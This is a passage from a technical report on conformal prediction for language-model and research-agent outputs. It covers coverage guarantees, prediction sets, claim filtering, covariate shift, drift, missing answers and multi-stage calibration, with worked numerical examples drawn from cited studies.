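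The proof only involves counting ranks. In the example, the 19 calibration scores and the score of the new case's true answer make 20 scores. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set contains the true answer if the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, which happens when it is among the lowest 18 of the 20. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. The proof doesn't require the agent's probabilities to be accurate.

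Using n + 1 instead of n matters when there are few calibration cases. With ten, the ordinary 90th percentile is the ninth-smallest score, which gives coverage of 9/11, or 82%. The conformal rule takes the tenth-smallest, which gives 10/11, or 91%. If no scores are tied, rounding up raises coverage above the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

The rule also sets a minimum number of calibration cases. For 99% coverage with 98 cases, the position is 99 × 0.99 = 98.01, which rounds up to 99. There is no 99th score, so the threshold is infinite and the set has to include every possible answer. With 99 cases, the position is exactly 99, and the threshold is the largest score. A finite interval therefore needs at least 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99%, and 999 for 99.9%. At the minimum, one mislabelled case can set the threshold and make every later set far too large.

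The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular set can fall below the target. With 19 cases and a 90% target, about 8% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 80%. With 999 cases, the coverage is usually within 2 percentage points of the target.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over new cases. If five sixths of an agent's questions are easy and one sixth are hard, sets that cover 98% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones still have 90% coverage overall. No method can guarantee the target coverage for every input without further assumptions about the data, as *A Gentle Introduction* notes for continuous distributions. But an evaluator who knows which questions are hard can calibrate the two groups separately if each has enough cases.

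### Why a poor score gives large sets

Calibration ensures coverage whatever the score, so a bad score affects only the size of the sets. If the score is a random number between 0 and 1, the 90% threshold will be about 0.9, and the set will keep each answer with a probability of about 90%. With four possible answers, the set will contain the true one 90% of the time but will keep 3.6 answers on average, so the reader learns almost nothing from it. Like Platt scaling, conformal calibration can't make a score better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

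Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, review 106 studies that apply conformal methods to language models. They describe several standard scores for questions with a fixed list of answers. The score in the example uses only each answer's probability. Another ranks the answers from most to least probable and uses the running total of their probabilities, so the set adapts to how the agent spread its probability. A variant of this score penalises answers far down the ranking, where the probabilities are unreliable, and tends to give smaller, more stable sets.

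Ashby and colleagues found that methods using only the text, for example by measuring agreement among repeated answers, tended to produce smaller sets and coverage closer to the target than methods using token probabilities. They had expected the opposite, because token probabilities carry more information than the text alone. The difference was larger for open-ended answers. This fits the results of Müller and colleagues. However, the methods came from studies with different models, tasks and error rates, which may explain some of the difference.

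### Widening numerical ranges

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used the FermiEval benchmark to show that conformal calibration can also correct overprecision. The benchmark's questions come from the Science Olympiad and ask for an order of magnitude, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). When small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave 99% ranges, those ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average.

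Asking for higher confidence barely changed coverage. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95%, and 64% for 99%.

To correct the ranges, Epstein and colleagues scored each calibration question by how far the true answer lay outside the model's range, in powers of ten. If the range is 10⁴ to 10⁶ and the true answer is 10⁹, the score is 3. If the true answer is inside the range, the score is minus the distance to the nearer end. They then found the threshold in the usual way and moved both ends of every new range outward by that many powers of ten. With a threshold of 3, a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ becomes 10⁹ to 10¹⁷.

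After this adjustment, coverage was close to the target for every model. The average interval score across three models, which penalises both width and misses, fell from 29 to 22 at the 90% level and from 293 to 119 at the 99% level. The score is in powers of ten, so even 22 means that the corrected ranges were very wide, sometimes missed by a long way, or both.

The adjustment also widens every range by the same amount, regardless of the question's difficulty. It corrects the average width without showing which estimates to trust least. For that, an evaluator would need a score that accounts for difficulty, such as each miss divided by the spread of the agent's repeated estimates.

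Epstein and colleagues suggest that the models neglect the tails of their probability distributions. Under their "perception tunnel" hypothesis, a model has a full distribution over the answer but uses only a slice of it in each response. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a request for a 99% range yields 99% of the slice, which is only 64% of the full distribution. Asking for a 99.8% range would barely help, because the missing probability lies outside the slice.

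The hypothesis explains why coverage levels off, but Epstein and colleagues assume it rather than test it directly. A model that habitually gives ranges of about the same width would produce the same pattern. If the hypothesis is right, each response draws on a different part of the model's belief, so an evaluator could recover the tails by asking many times and taking extreme values of the reported endpoints. Even then, the range would reflect the model's full belief, which may be wrong.

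Evaluators without calibration cases can instead build ranges from token probabilities, but this method offers no guarantee of coverage. For GPT-4o-mini, it raised coverage to 90% when the target was 99%, but it made the interval score worse when the target was 90%.

The tested models are small and old, and Vivalt's results suggest that newer models' ranges may need less widening. An evaluator can still run the procedure on newer models, because it adds little width to ranges that were already good.

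### Sampling answers until the set is good enough

The basic procedure checks every possible answer, which is impossible when the answer is free text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling instead. The system repeats three steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
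3. Stop if the set's confidence score is high enough, or if the system has reached its limit on samples (20 in their experiments).

If each sample independently has a 30% chance of being acceptable, six samples have an 88% chance of including at least one acceptable answer and seven have a 92% chance, so a 90% target needs seven. Real samples aren't independent and nobody knows their chance of success, so the stopping rule has to be calibrated.

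The system needs thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping. Quach and colleagues try many combinations on the calibration cases and run a statistical test on each. A combination fails on a case when the set contains no acceptable answer, and the null hypothesis is that it fails more often than permitted. For example, if the permitted failure rate is 20%, a combination that fails on 12 of 100 calibration cases would pass a single test at the 5% level, because a combination with a true failure rate of 20% would fail on 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. From the combinations that pass after a correction for multiple testing, they choose one that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

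This gives Quach and colleagues a stronger guarantee than the basic procedure does. For at least 95% of calibration sets, the failure rate on new cases will be within the permitted limit. If no combination of thresholds passes, the system abstains, which can happen when the model is too weak for the task. If each sample had only a 5% chance of being acceptable, 20 independent samples would all fail 36% of the time, and no choice of thresholds could bring the failure rate down to 20%.

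In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. The choice of score again determined the size of the sets. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets that were on average less than half the size of those from a rule that only counted samples.

The meaning of the guarantee depends on the definition of "acceptable". A summary counted as acceptable if enough of its wording overlapped with a human summary, so it could still contain a factual error. The guarantee also doesn't indicate which answer in the set is acceptable. Quach and colleagues partly address this with a second calibration that highlights individual sentences likely to be correct.

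### Deleting doubtful claims

Readers usually want one report rather than a set of alternatives. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) provides a factuality guarantee for a single text by removing its least certain claims. The text represents a prediction set made up of all the more specific statements that imply it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" represents a set that includes a statement for each Kentucky town where he could have been born. Removing a claim makes the text vaguer and the set larger, so the text is compatible with more possible truths.

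"Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees" describes a method that splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. The best score tested came from sampling five more answers and counting how many contained the claim. For each calibration answer, a person marks which claims are false, and the evaluator records the highest score of any false claim. The conformal rule turns these values into a threshold. In a new answer, the system deletes every claim that doesn't score above the threshold and merges the rest into a new text. With a target of 80%, at least 80% of the edited texts should contain no false claim.

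Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. On short biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised it by about 15 points, and on mathematics problems, removing only about a tenth raised it by a similar amount. The biographies lost the most because GPT-4 made up the most claims there. One answer about a political activist named his party, described his campaigns and called him a noted historian, but the edited version kept only his occupation, region of origin, and years of birth and death.

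### Steps that depend on one another

Checking claims separately can leave gaps in an argument. In the standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the step "p² is even" follows from the earlier step "p² = 2q²". If the system deletes the earlier step and keeps the later one, the reader can't tell why p² is even.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a deducibility graph, where each claim is a node with arrows from the claims it rests on. The system first removes claims whose risk score is too high, then removes any claim that depends on a removed one. Calibration sets the risk threshold so that, in the chosen share of cases, every remaining claim and everything it rests on are correct.

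A perfect graph would connect every justified claim to the established facts and leave out every unjustified one, so no filtering would be needed. In practice, the system must use an approximate graph. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which applies the approach to scientific text, points out that even a perfect graph may not be unique. If a claim follows from either of two premises, a graph might record only one. The system would then delete the claim whenever it deleted that premise, even if the other premise remained.

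### What is lost when many claims go

Stricter targets require more deletions, and the deleted claims are often true. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that the graph method deletes up to 60% of true claims when the target is above 90%. The loss was even greater on 202 mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 7.3 claims and most were entirely correct, but at a target of 97% the method kept only 0.73 claims per problem.

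Much of this loss comes from scoring claims by how often they reappear in repeated answers. One solution, whose 12 claims were all correct, used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The model rarely used that approach again, so important steps scored zero and the method deleted all 12 claims. This is a serious weakness for research, where an agent's work may be worth reading because it reaches a conclusion in an unusual way.

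Hittesdorf and colleagues replaced the hand-made score with a learned one that combines up to 30 features, including how often a claim reappears, whether it is consistent with earlier steps, and its position in the graph. They trained it by simulating calibration and deletion, replacing the yes-or-no decisions with smooth approximations. The learned score kept 9 of the 12 claims in the Vieta solution. At the 97% target, it kept 1.76 claims per problem, an increase of 141%, but coverage was up to half a percentage point below the target and about three quarters of the text was still deleted.

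The gains were smaller on a second dataset with shorter chains of reasoning, and the older score sometimes kept more claims. On the mathematics problems, the learned method rejected every claim at targets of 98% and above. Few of the calibration solutions contained errors, so the threshold depended on a handful of cases.

Removing uncertain claims from a text can mislead readers even if every remaining claim is true. Suppose an agent reports that a drug shrank tumours in one group of mice and had no effect in another. Deleting the second claim because it is less certain would leave readers with a false impression. Someone using this method should therefore mark doubtful claims or list them separately, rather than remove them without comment.

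Deletion can also make the guarantee easy to meet, because an empty text contains no false claims. Suppose the target is 80% and the system returns 100 texts, of which 50 are empty and 30 others contain no false claims. The system has met the target, but 40% of the non-empty texts contain a false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto found little sign of this in the biographies, most of which lost about half their claims.

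*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) offers a guarantee that applies only to accepted outputs. The method multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct given the steps before it, and accepts the output if the product is at least 1 − α. With a 90% target, it would accept ten steps at 99% each, which multiply to 90.4%, but reject ten steps at 98% each, which multiply to 81.7%. The proof treats this product as the true probability that every step is correct, so the guarantee depends on accurate step probabilities, unlike the basic conformal guarantee.

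### Certifying an agent by asking repeatedly

Most commercial agents reveal only their answers. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, shows how to build prediction sets from answers alone. The evaluator asks each question about ten times, groups the answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy, and ranks the groups by size. The right answer's score is its rank. Suppose that in 19 calibration cases the right answer ranks first 16 times, second twice and fourth once. The 18th smallest score is 2, so the evaluator keeps the two most common answers for each new question.

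Mouzouni also gives each agent a "reliability level", which is the number of calibration cases in which the agent's most common answer is right, divided by n + 1, where n is the total number of calibration cases. If the answer is right in 54 of 60 cases, the level is 54/61, or 89%. A person only has to mark the most common answer in each case right or wrong, and Mouzouni recommends checking 50 to 100 cases. GPT-4.1 had a level of 94.6% on primary-school mathematics. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano had 89.8% there and 66.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

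The level is a weaker guarantee than it appears, because the conformal proof requires the evaluator to choose the target before seeing the calibration results, and here the results determine the target. If an agent's most common answer is right 90% of the time, about 43% of calibration sets with 50 cases would give a level above 90%. It is safer to treat the level as an ordinary estimate of accuracy and report its confidence interval.

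If the right answer never appears among the samples, no set built from them can contain it, so coverage can fall below the target on hard questions. On questions that the models could solve, coverage stayed above 93% in every test. Another danger is a wrong answer that appears often in the samples. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) gives an invented example in which a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers Sydney nine times and Canberra, the correct answer, once.

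Their system can build a prediction set from the sampled answers, but it first decides whether to answer, abstaining unless its uncertainty score is below a calibrated cutoff. In the example, semantic entropy gives a score of 0.55, just under the cutoff of 0.58, so the system would answer Sydney. Karimi and colleagues raise the score when the leading group of answers looks fragile, for instance because its members differ in meaning. This adjustment brings the score to 0.62, so the system abstains. It helps with borderline cases like this one, but not when all ten answers are the same wrong answer.

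Despite the paper's title, Mouzouni's experiments used single questions rather than long agent runs. Stopping early, once the ranking was clear, cut the cost by about half, but repeating a research project even five times may be too expensive. It is also much harder to tell whether two research conclusions mean the same thing than whether two answers to a sum match.

### Prediction sets for research decisions

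An agent's choices during a project are easier to calibrate than its conclusions, because each choice can have a short list of options. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a small model called DCRM that reads a summary of the project's question, hypotheses, methods and evidence. For a given decision, such as whether the evidence is sufficient or whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon the current direction, it gives each option a probability. Conformal calibration then turns these probabilities into a set of options that the agent can pass to a stronger model or a person.

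The benchmark has 2,000 invented cases covering ten types of decision. With a coverage target of 95%, DCRM's sets contained the labelled answer 97.1% of the time and averaged 1.515 options. A version trained without the project summary had similar coverage, 96.7%, but its sets averaged 3.557 options.

Because its score was poor, that second version produced sets that were valid but barely more informative than the full list of options. The ten types of decision have 3.7 options on average, and the sets kept 96% of them. The option it rated most probable matched the label 27.8% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would.

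DCRM's coverage is less impressive than it looks because Zeng and colleagues calibrated each type of decision separately, with only 20 to 29 cases per type. With so few cases, the conformal threshold for a 95% target is always the largest calibration score, which would give 95% to 97% coverage on exchangeable cases. The calibration and test cases also came from different research fields, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply, although coverage held up in this test.

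A bigger problem is that written rules, not researchers, determined the right answers. DCRM was trained on cases labelled by the same rules and matched the label 89.4% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had no such training, matched it 36.4% of the time. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Zeng and colleagues also had a model answer 60 cases without seeing the labels. It agreed with the rules on 15 of them (25%), compared with 23% for random choice. The experiment doesn't show that the rules' answers are good research decisions, although disagreement with one model doesn't prove that the rules are wrong.

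DCRM's 97.1% is therefore the rate at which its sets contain the answer that the rules give. Recalibrating the model on expert-labelled cases would instead make coverage the rate at which the sets contain the expert's decision. But if DCRM's probabilities follow the rules and not expert judgement, the sets would grow to include nearly every option.

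## Where conformal guarantees fail in open-ended research

A conformal guarantee requires calibration cases with known answers, and new cases that are exchangeable with them. Open-ended research often lacks one or both. Statisticians have partial remedies for most of the resulting failures, but each remedy needs something extra, such as a record of how the agent chose its experiments.

### The agent chooses what to study

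Suppose an evaluator calibrates a chemistry agent's predicted yields on reactions drawn at random from a catalogue, but the agent then runs only the reactions it expects to do best. If its errors are larger on those reactions, the threshold set during calibration is too low, and the predicted ranges miss the true yields too often. This is an example of covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes but the relation between a case and its outcome stays the same. *Robust Validation* (2020) found that on nine standard datasets, ordinary conformal ranges often fell short of their target coverage even when the shift was small.

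Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by weighting the calibration cases. The weight of a case x is

w(x) = (probability of x among new cases) / (probability of x among calibration cases)

The threshold is then the smallest score such that calibration cases scoring at or below it have at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

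They tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. On a deliberately shifted test set, ordinary ranges covered 82.2% of outcomes, ranges using the true weights covered 90.8%, and ranges using weights estimated from the data covered 91.0%. The evaluator estimates the weights by training a classifier to distinguish new cases from calibration cases. If the classifier gives a case probability p of being new, its weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This requires many new cases, but not their outcomes. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that in large samples, estimated weights can give less variable coverage than the true ones.

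The wing data had only five input variables, but a research agent's cases are mostly text. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) point out that similar wording is a poor guide to whether a model will answer two questions equally reliably, so good weights are hard to derive from text. They instead compute a confidence score from the model's internal layers and expect this score to rank answers better in a new domain. They acknowledge that a better score doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

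Weighting also reduces how much the calibration set is worth. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted cases it is equivalent to is

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose an agent has 100 calibration experiments. Ninety are of a kind it now rarely runs and have a weight of 0.1 each, and the other ten are of a kind it favours and have a weight of 5 each. The weights sum to 9 + 50 = 59 and their squares to 0.9 + 250 = 250.9, so the effective sample size is 59²/250.9, or about 14.

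If the next experiment also has weight 5, it holds 5/64 of the total weight, or 7.8%. For a 90% target, the threshold is then at least as high as the largest score among the ten favoured experiments. For a 95% target, the calibration cases hold only 92.2% of the weight, so the threshold is infinite and the agent would have to report that any outcome is possible.

Weighting cannot help with a kind of experiment that had no chance of appearing in the calibration set. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the theorem requires calibration cases to be possible wherever new cases can fall. Even a small region with few calibration cases can loosen the bounds on coverage. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Any coverage bound that scales with the largest weight is then as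 loose as if the whole calibration set were about 21 times smaller.

The share of true hypotheses can also change when an agent moves to a new topic. If true hypotheses still look like earlier true ones, and false ones like earlier false ones, the evaluator can instead weight cases by whether the hypothesis is true. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this kind of change as label shift. To set the weights, the evaluator needs to know at least roughly what share of hypotheses are true in the new topic.

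### Earlier results influence the next choice

The weights above assume that the agent's choice of a new case doesn't depend on the calibration data. An agent breaks this assumption when it learns from those data and then picks its next experiment. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, studied this in protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes a new one that it predicts will be better.

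For each possible value of the new protein's measurement, their method replaces one measured protein at a time in the training data with the new protein and retrains the model. It then calculates the weights from how likely each retrained model would have been to propose the protein left out. If data are plentiful, the evaluator can instead hold back calibration cases from the model. The choice of a new protein then doesn't depend on those cases, so the simpler weights are enough.

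Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with known brightness. A model trained on 96, 192 or 384 of them proposed a variant, and a setting controlled how strongly it favoured high predicted brightness. With a 90% target, average coverage was close to 90% and never exceeded 92.4%. But when the model had few training examples and strongly favoured high predicted brightness, many of the predicted ranges spanned every brightness value in the dataset.

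They ran a test with held-back data about proteins from the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. With 10,000 calibration cases, coverage was again close to 90%, but at the most aggressive setting more than 17% of the prediction sets were infinite. The guarantee held, but it often gave the designer no information about the proteins the model rated most promising.

The ranges can still help a designer decide how far to depart from known proteins. When the goal was red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising as the setting became more aggressive, but beyond a moderate setting, the range for a proposed protein fell entirely above the brightness of a known parent protein less often. A designer who looked only at the predictions would have chosen too aggressive a setting.

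An agent usually makes such choices over many rounds. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction can in theory handle any dependence between cases, provided their joint distribution has a known density. The general method is impractical because it adds up the probability of every order in which the cases could have occurred, and 19 calibration cases plus one new case have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The paper also derives practical versions for agents whose choices change only the mix of cases, and reports that these kept their coverage on simulated protein design and active learning (where a model picks its own training examples) when earlier methods failed.

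All these methods need the probability that the agent would have chosen each experiment. A conventional optimiser can supply it because its selection rule is a formula, but a language model that chooses an experiment after reading its own notes has no such formula. A team could have the language model list candidate experiments and let a simple program draw from the list with recorded probabilities. The probability of drawing each candidate from the list would then be known, but the list would still depend on earlier results in a way that nobody can calculate.

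### Conditions drift

Weighting for covariate shift also assumes that each experiment would still give the same distribution of outcomes. This can stop being true when a laboratory changes its supplier, a database's maintainers revise its records, or a company replaces the model behind the agent.

A new model is the easiest of these changes to handle, because the evaluator can run it on the stored calibration cases and compute a new threshold. This works only if the answers to those cases are still correct and weren't in the new model's training data. Changes in the laboratory or the field require new calibration cases.

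Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, instead adjusts the ranges as outcomes arrive. In a simple version with a 90% target, each miss widens future ranges by nine units and each hit narrows them by one. If the ranges stay within fixed limits, there must be about nine hits for every miss over the long run, however conditions change.

As Prinster and colleagues point out, that guarantee is about the long run, so it does not protect any particular prediction. After a sudden change, the ranges could miss ten times in a row and make up for it with later hits. The method also needs each outcome soon after the prediction. If outcomes take six months and the agent makes 100 predictions a month, it will make 600 predictions before the first correction.

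Prinster and colleagues summarise another approach, taken by Barber and colleagues in 2023. The evaluator fixes the weights in advance, for example by giving older cases less weight, and a theorem limits how far coverage can fall below the target. The shortfall is small if the cases with the most weight closely resemble the new one. But to calculate the limit, the evaluator would have to know how much conditions have changed, which is usually uncertain.

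Favouring recent cases has a drawback too, because it reduces the effective sample size. If each case has 5% less weight than the one after it, that size never exceeds 39, however long the record is. That may be enough for a 90% target, but it is too small for a 99% one.

### Average coverage hides the novel questions

Conformal coverage is an average over all questions, but readers of research often care most about the unusual ones. If 90% of an agent's questions are routine, prediction sets that contain the correct answer for every routine question but only half of the novel ones still meet a 95% coverage target.

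No method can fix this completely. Suppose the input is a temperature, and the agent asks about exactly 341.27 degrees. No calibration case has that exact temperature, so the data can't rule out unusual behavior there. A method that guaranteed coverage at almost every exact temperature, whatever the true distribution, would have to allow for any outcome. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved a result of this kind, which Tibshirani and colleagues restate. Such a method must give ranges of infinite average length at any input that has no chance of recurring exactly.

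Calibrating routine and novel questions separately requires a rule that sorts them before anyone knows the outcome, such as whether a question has close precedents in the literature. If one question in ten is novel, the evaluator also needs about 190 calibration cases to get the 19 novel ones required for a 95% target. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest giving more weight to calibration cases close to the new one, which provides approximate coverage for a neighbourhood of similar inputs, but novel questions have few such neighbours.

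### The right answer never appears

When an agent answers in free text, the evaluator usually builds the prediction set from sampled answers, which may not include the right one. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) add a label for "everything else", meaning every answer the model did not produce. A set with this label always contains the right answer but tells the reader little, so the researchers try to use the label as rarely as possible.

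To decide when to use it, they estimate the missing mass, the probability that the model hasn't yet given the right answer. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of distinct answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. In the earlier example of a drug for pain, the ten answers had three meanings, which appeared seven times, twice and once. Only one meaning appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 1/10, or 10%.

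They also derive an estimate of how much another sample would help. It is twice the number of distinct answers seen exactly twice, divided by the square of the number of samples. In the example this is 2 × 1/10² = 2 percentage points. The system keeps sampling until the expected gain falls below a cutoff, so it draws more samples on questions where new answers are still turning up.

Noorani and colleagues compared their system with the sampling method of Quach and colleagues and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, with the same average number of samples for each. They added the "everything else" label to both older methods, which otherwise cannot represent a missing answer. The table shows the share of sets that needed the label.

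| Task | Coverage target | Quach and colleagues | SCOPE-Gen | Missing-mass method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Reasoning about dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |

The figures varied a lot depending on how the researchers split the questions into calibration and test sets. The 16% figure, for example, has a reported spread of 14 percentage points. The models, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, were also small and are now old. Stronger models should need the label less often on these tasks, but research questions are harder.

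The missing-mass estimate fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. No answer appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though the right answer is missing. Calibration still protects average coverage, but it makes the sets much less informative. If this failure occurs on 8% of calibration questions and the target is 95%, the threshold rises to the maximum score and every set includes "everything else".

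In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead calculate which target error rates are achievable. Suppose the evaluator samples 20 answers to each of 99 calibration questions, and 14 questions get no acceptable answer. Even a set with all 20 answers would fail on those 14. The paper gives the lowest achievable error rate as 14/100, or 14%. But its rule for choosing a threshold adds one to the number of failures, so the lowest target it can meet is 15%.

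In tests of five open-weight models on six question-answering datasets, coverage usually missed the target when the permitted error rate was below this minimum, and met it otherwise. More samples lowered the minimum, but each extra sample helped less than the one before.

The 14 unanswerable questions have no score for the right answer. Wang and colleagues give such questions an infinite score and warn that dropping them from the calibration set distorts the calibration. If the evaluator dropped the 14 questions and calibrated for 90% coverage on the rest, true coverage on similar new questions would be only about 0.9 × 86% = 77%.

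For a research agent, "everything else" works like the catch-all hypothesis in Bayesian updating. From a set containing two proposed mechanisms and "everything else", the reader learns that the agent's list of explanations may be incomplete and that testing the two mechanisms against each other may not be enough.

### There is no answer key

Calibration requires known outcomes, but novel findings may take years to confirm or refute, and many are never tested in a second study. Vivalt could score only about a tenth of her forecasting questions, even though she had registered plans to work from.

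The claims whose outcomes are known early may also be unrepresentative. Cheap experiments get repeated sooner than expensive ones. If cost is the only reason that outcomes are missing, the evaluator can give more weight to the expensive experiments that do have outcomes, much as in covariate shift. But if laboratories publish only successful replications, whether an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself, and weighting by cost can't correct the resulting bias. The evaluator would have to pick a random sample of claims in advance and pay to have all of them tested.

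Evaluators often use a language model to judge the answers instead. The conformal proof still works, but it only guarantees that a set will probably contain an answer the judge accepts. Li and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as correct if another model rated its wording as similar enough to the reference answer. An answer can pass that test and still be wrong, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while barely changing its wording.

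An evaluator can recover a weaker guarantee by measuring how often the judge is wrong. If a set contains no right answer, the judge either rejected everything in it or accepted a wrong answer. So if the judge rejects everything in at most 10% of sets, and another 5% of sets contain an accepted answer but no right one, true coverage is at least 85%.

To find that 5%, experts have to check a random sample of sets. If they check 100 and find five wrongly accepted, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to 11%. A cautious evaluator would then claim coverage of only 79%. The experts' checks also need to cover the kinds of claims the agent will make, since a judge that does well on textbook chemistry may do badly on new chemistry.

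### Errors add up over a project

Separate guarantees for each of a research project's many stages give a much weaker guarantee for the whole project. If each of ten stages has 95% coverage, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 50% (ten times 5%), so without further assumptions the joint guarantee is only 50%. Actual joint coverage would be about 60% if the misses were independent, and 95% if they always happened in the same projects.

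The evaluator could aim for 99.5% coverage at each stage, which guarantees 95% joint coverage, but this requires at least 199 calibration cases per stage and produces larger sets. Larger sets are a problem because the agent has to follow up every option. Zeng and colleagues' model had 97.1% coverage and an average of 1.515 options per set. Over ten such decisions, joint coverage could be as low as 71%, and the agent would have about 64 paths to follow on average if the set sizes were independent.

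Stages also affect one another. An evaluator may have calibrated the statistical analysis stage on clean datasets, but in a real project that stage receives whatever the data-cleaning stage produced. If data cleaning introduced an error, the new case no longer resembles the calibration cases, and even the 95% guarantee for the analysis alone may not hold.

Calibrating on whole projects avoids both problems, because each project counts as one case and its stages can depend on one another in any way. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, do this for chains of reasoning. Their method, CROP, gives every step a risk score and keeps the steps up to the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. A person or another model then reviews the rest.

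To set the threshold, the evaluator uses past traces in which someone has marked the incorrect steps. For each candidate threshold, the evaluator counts the traces whose kept part would contain an error. CROP uses the highest threshold at which (count + 1) / (number of traces + 1) is no more than the permitted error rate. With 99 traces and a permitted rate of 5%, the kept part can contain an error in at most four traces.

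At that rate, CROP kept 97.2% of steps on arithmetic problems, compared with 95.8% for a rule that accepts or rejects whole traces. On GSM8K it kept 81.6% against 77.9%, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. Cheung and colleagues then had four other models complete the solutions from the kept steps. The models got more correct answers than with the best alternative in five of eight comparisons, with gains of up to 5.5 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse on both sets of problems.

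The benefit depended on CROP stopping in time. On faulty traces where it stopped at or before the first error, models did about 6 points better with the kept steps than with the question alone. When it kept an error, they did 20 points worse. A certified opening that contains a mistake could mislead a reviewer of a research project in the same way.

CROP's guarantee is also an average, and Cheung and colleagues found that errors got through more often on the longest traces and the hardest problems. The guarantee covers only the errors that annotators marked, not the final answer. For research, the largest obstacle is probably the calibration data, because someone would have to check every step of dozens of past projects. It would take less work to calibrate on one recurring part of a project, such as data preparation, where past errors are easier to find.

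### Where calibration cases do exist

Conformal methods are most useful for the repetitive work that makes up much of an open-ended project. Laboratories run the same assay (a standard test for one property) on thousands of samples. An agent that predicts the results can check each prediction within days against a measurement on a fixed numerical scale, with no need for a judge. The virus-shell experiment had more than eight million measured sequences, and even the fluorescence experiment, with a few hundred, gave usable ranges when the proteins were similar to those in the model's training data.

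Standard analyses can supply calibration cases too. If an agent regularly estimates the effect of a treatment from trial data, the evaluator can add effects of known size to old datasets and record how far off the agent's estimates are. If it regularly assigns cells to types, experts can label a random sample. To avoid covariate shift, the added effects have to resemble real ones, and the labelled cells have to come from the same tissues and instruments as the new ones.

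An evaluator can keep such a calibration set current by reserving a small share of the assay budget for samples chosen at random instead of by the agent. These samples show the ranges' coverage across the whole catalogue, and their known selection probabilities provide a sound basis for weights. If coverage on these samples starts to fall, the laboratory's conditions have probably changed.

Suppose an agent predicts how strongly 200 compounds bind to a protein and then proposes a mechanism to explain the pattern. With enough past assays from the same laboratory, conformal prediction can give each compound a range so that, on average, 90% of the ranges contain the measured value. This guarantee doesn't cover the mechanism, so the report should state the agent's confidence in the mechanism separately. The 90% is an average over all 200 compounds, and it may not hold for the few strongest binders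 that the agent picks out to report.

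## Deciding which findings to report

How much a finding should convince a reader depends partly on what else the agent tried. A null hypothesis states that there is no effect, and a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, and all 20 null hypotheses are true. The chance of no false positives is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the agent has a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive to report. If it reports only one, with a p-value of 0.03, a reader can't tell it apart from the result of a single planned test.

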